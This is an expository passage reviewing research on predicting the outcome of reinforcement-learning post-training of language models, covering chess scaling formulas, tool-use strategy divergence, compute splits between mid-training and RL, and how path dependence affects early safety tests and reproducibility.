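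A model that occasionally shows a behaviour may still fail to acquire it through reinforcement learning. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters showed a target behaviour 3.9% of the time and failed to acquire it when the reward was sparse. A version that earlier fine-tuning had raised to 26.6% succeeded. If the chance of success were equal on every prompt, a rate of 3.9% would produce at least one success in about 27% of groups of eight attempts, so the failure needs further explanation. Both versions acquired the behaviour when the reward was dense, meaning it gave more frequent feedback.

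### Predicting the score from the pretraining loss

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tried to predict the result of RL from an even earlier point. They used chess, where they could control all the training data and check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used SFT to teach them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. They then ran RL on chess puzzles, starting from checkpoints of four model sizes. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

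Their formula for the score after RL is

*R* = *f*(*L*) + *g*(*N*, *T*) · (log₁₀ *C* − log₁₀ *C*₀)

where *L* is the pretraining loss, *N* the number of parameters, *T* the number of pretraining tokens and *C* the computation spent on RL. The first term is the score at a reference amount of RL, *C*₀. The function *g* is the number of points gained each time RL computation increases tenfold. If the reference score is 40% and *g* is 5 points, for example, a tenth of the reference computation should give 35%.

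Pretraining loss predicted the ranking of scores after RL, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.93 for a small amount of RL and 0.99 for a large amount. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during RL. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics across 14 checkpoints of a billion-parameter language model.

This is compatible with the warning that the loss can mislead. The chess models differed mainly in size and amount of pretraining, so a lower loss usually meant a better player overall. In the SFT studies, the models differed in what or how they were taught, so a measure can improve for reasons that don't help RL. The formula may also fail beyond the range Shen and colleagues tested. It describes only the part of RL before scores level off, and very long pretraining made OLMo-1B worse after instruction tuning.

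### A predictable score and a different strategy

The chess formula predicts how many puzzles a model will solve, but not how RL will change its choice of moves. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's three most likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, and sometimes instead raised the probability of a wrong move that was already likely. The average over many puzzles can rise smoothly even when the model changes differently from puzzle to puzzle.

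Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, give a clearer example of models that score equally but use different strategies. They trained three versions of a model that answers questions about images and can use two tools, one to enlarge part of an image and one to run code. The SFT examples differed between versions in their number of tool calls, but the RL that followed was identical.

| Calls in each tool-using SFT example | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after RL | Attempts using tools after SFT | Attempts using tools after RL |
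|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3% | 67.7% | 67.7% | 75.0% |
| 2 or 3 | 47.4% | 67.7% | 58.5% | 20.8% |
| 4 or more | 43.5% | 66.2% | 50.6% | 5.4% |

The final accuracies are almost equal, but one version uses tools in three-quarters of its attempts and another hardly ever does.

An idealised model of RL helps to explain how this can happen. Let *A* be the overall success rate, *I* the share of attempts that use tools, *C* the success rate with tools and *D* the success rate without them. Hu and colleagues show that

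d*A*/d*t* = *A*(1 − *A*)

d*I*/d*t* = *I*(1 − *I*)(*C* − *D*)

The first equation contains only *A*, so the starting score determines every later score. The second depends on which strategy works better. Suppose two models both use tools half the time and both score 50%. One succeeds in 90% of its attempts with tools and 10% of those without, and the other has these rates reversed. Their scores follow the same curve, but the first ends up using tools in 90% of its attempts and the second in 10%. In the experiment, however, the version trained on two or three calls started 12 points behind the version trained on one call and still caught up, which cannot happen in the idealised model.

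The strategy may also be predictable from how much the tools hurt a model's accuracy before RL. At that stage, taking the tools away raised accuracy by 0.3 points in the version trained on one call, by 14.7 points in the version trained on two or three, and by 20.1 points in the version trained on four or more. The more the tools hurt a model at the start, the less it used them after RL. Three runs are very few, but the result agrees with the idealised model. Brown and Young predicted maze agents' preferences from their training history, which also suggests that strategies can be forecast. Such forecasts don't remove the chance differences between runs of the same recipe.

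### Preparing a model for RL

A developer who can tell that a checkpoint is not ready for RL can try to improve it first. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and RL. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Mid-training and RL then concentrated on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could sometimes solve. The hardest test problems took 15 to 20 operations, and the pretrained model almost never solved them. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

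RL takes more compute per problem than mid-training because the model generates several attempts and then learns from them. The researchers estimate that 100 RL steps, with 1,024 problems per step and six attempts per problem, take as much compute as mid-training on about 2.1 billion tokens.

On problems with 11 to 14 operations, pass@1 was highest when RL received 20% of the computation, and on the hardest problems it was highest when RL received 80%. Mid-training seems to make the model reliable on problems like those it was trained on, while RL does more to extend it to harder ones. With larger compute budgets, however, using all the computation for RL, with no mid-training, gave the best pass@128 on the hardest problems. The best split therefore depends on the compute budget, the difficulty of the target problems and how many attempts the model will get.

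The choice of RL problems also mattered. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42%. Problems with 17 to 20 operations were too hard for the model to make much progress. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend choosing problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves given many, and updating the selection as the model improves.

Sometimes a small amount of earlier data is enough to prepare a model for RL. In another experiment, pretraining used mostly problems about animals in zoos, with a few very simple ones about teachers in schools. RL then used both settings equally. When school problems made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, RL failed to make the model good at them. At 1%, it succeeded even on school problems with 20 operations. When the school problems in pretraining instead covered the full range of difficulty, 0.1% was enough for substantial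 transfer.

Developers can also use SFT to prepare a model for RL, as Gandhi and colleagues did by teaching it useful reasoning habits. Zhang, Xu and colleagues instead changed how much each token in the SFT examples counts. Suppose a stronger model wrote the examples, and after a certain opening it produces a particular continuation 72% of the time, while the model in training does so 2% of the time. The model in training will rarely produce that continuation during RL, so teaching it the opening helps little. Their method therefore multiplies the loss on the opening by 0.02/0.72, or about 0.03, before applying limits that keep the weights stable. One Qwen3 model trained with this method and then RL solved 38.3% of a set of logic puzzles on the first attempt, compared with 13.1% after ordinary SFT and the same RL.

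Hu and colleagues found that their SFT examples with many tool calls contained little reasoning before each call, so they kept the quarter of the data with the most reasoning per call. Given about the same total amount of SFT, a model trained on that quarter did better after RL on all five benchmarks than one trained on all the data.

### Early tests and early interventions

Hebbar and Hubinger expect strong path dependence to make early tests and corrections more useful but results harder to reproduce. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, they write that early tests are desirable because some safety tests might work only while a model is fairly simple. For example, researchers might be able to confirm that a model answers questions honestly, but lose that ability once it becomes more capable. If path dependence is weak, they suggest, early corrections might be only "shallow patches"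 that later training erases.

The evidence for early interventions is stronger than the evidence for early tests. The safety text used by Lu and colleagues made refusals more durable, but a test right after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would have missed the effect. An early test would have detected in-context learning in the transformers trained by Singh, Chan and colleagues, but the models later lost that ability. Path dependence makes an early test informative only if the test measures something that lasts and affects later learning.

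Hebbar and Hubinger point out that if path dependence is strong, laboratories might have to copy a training procedure very exactly to reproduce each other's results, especially if safety-related properties are more sensitive to small changes than capabilities are. It would also be hard to design training that always favours one kind of solution, such as the smallest circuit, because reaching that solution would depend on the route taken in training.

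They suggest that if safety and capability are closely linked, a laboratory that copied a procedure badly would probably damage both and easily notice the loss of capability. Hu and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this, because their models reached nearly the same accuracy but differed greatly in tool use. Tool use is not a safety property, but safety-related behaviour might differ in the same way. Sharing a checkpoint instead of a recipe would remove the differences that arise before that point, but later training could still introduce new ones, as it did in McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT. A laboratory that needs a particular behaviour therefore has to test each finished model for it, even when the recipe and the score are the same.
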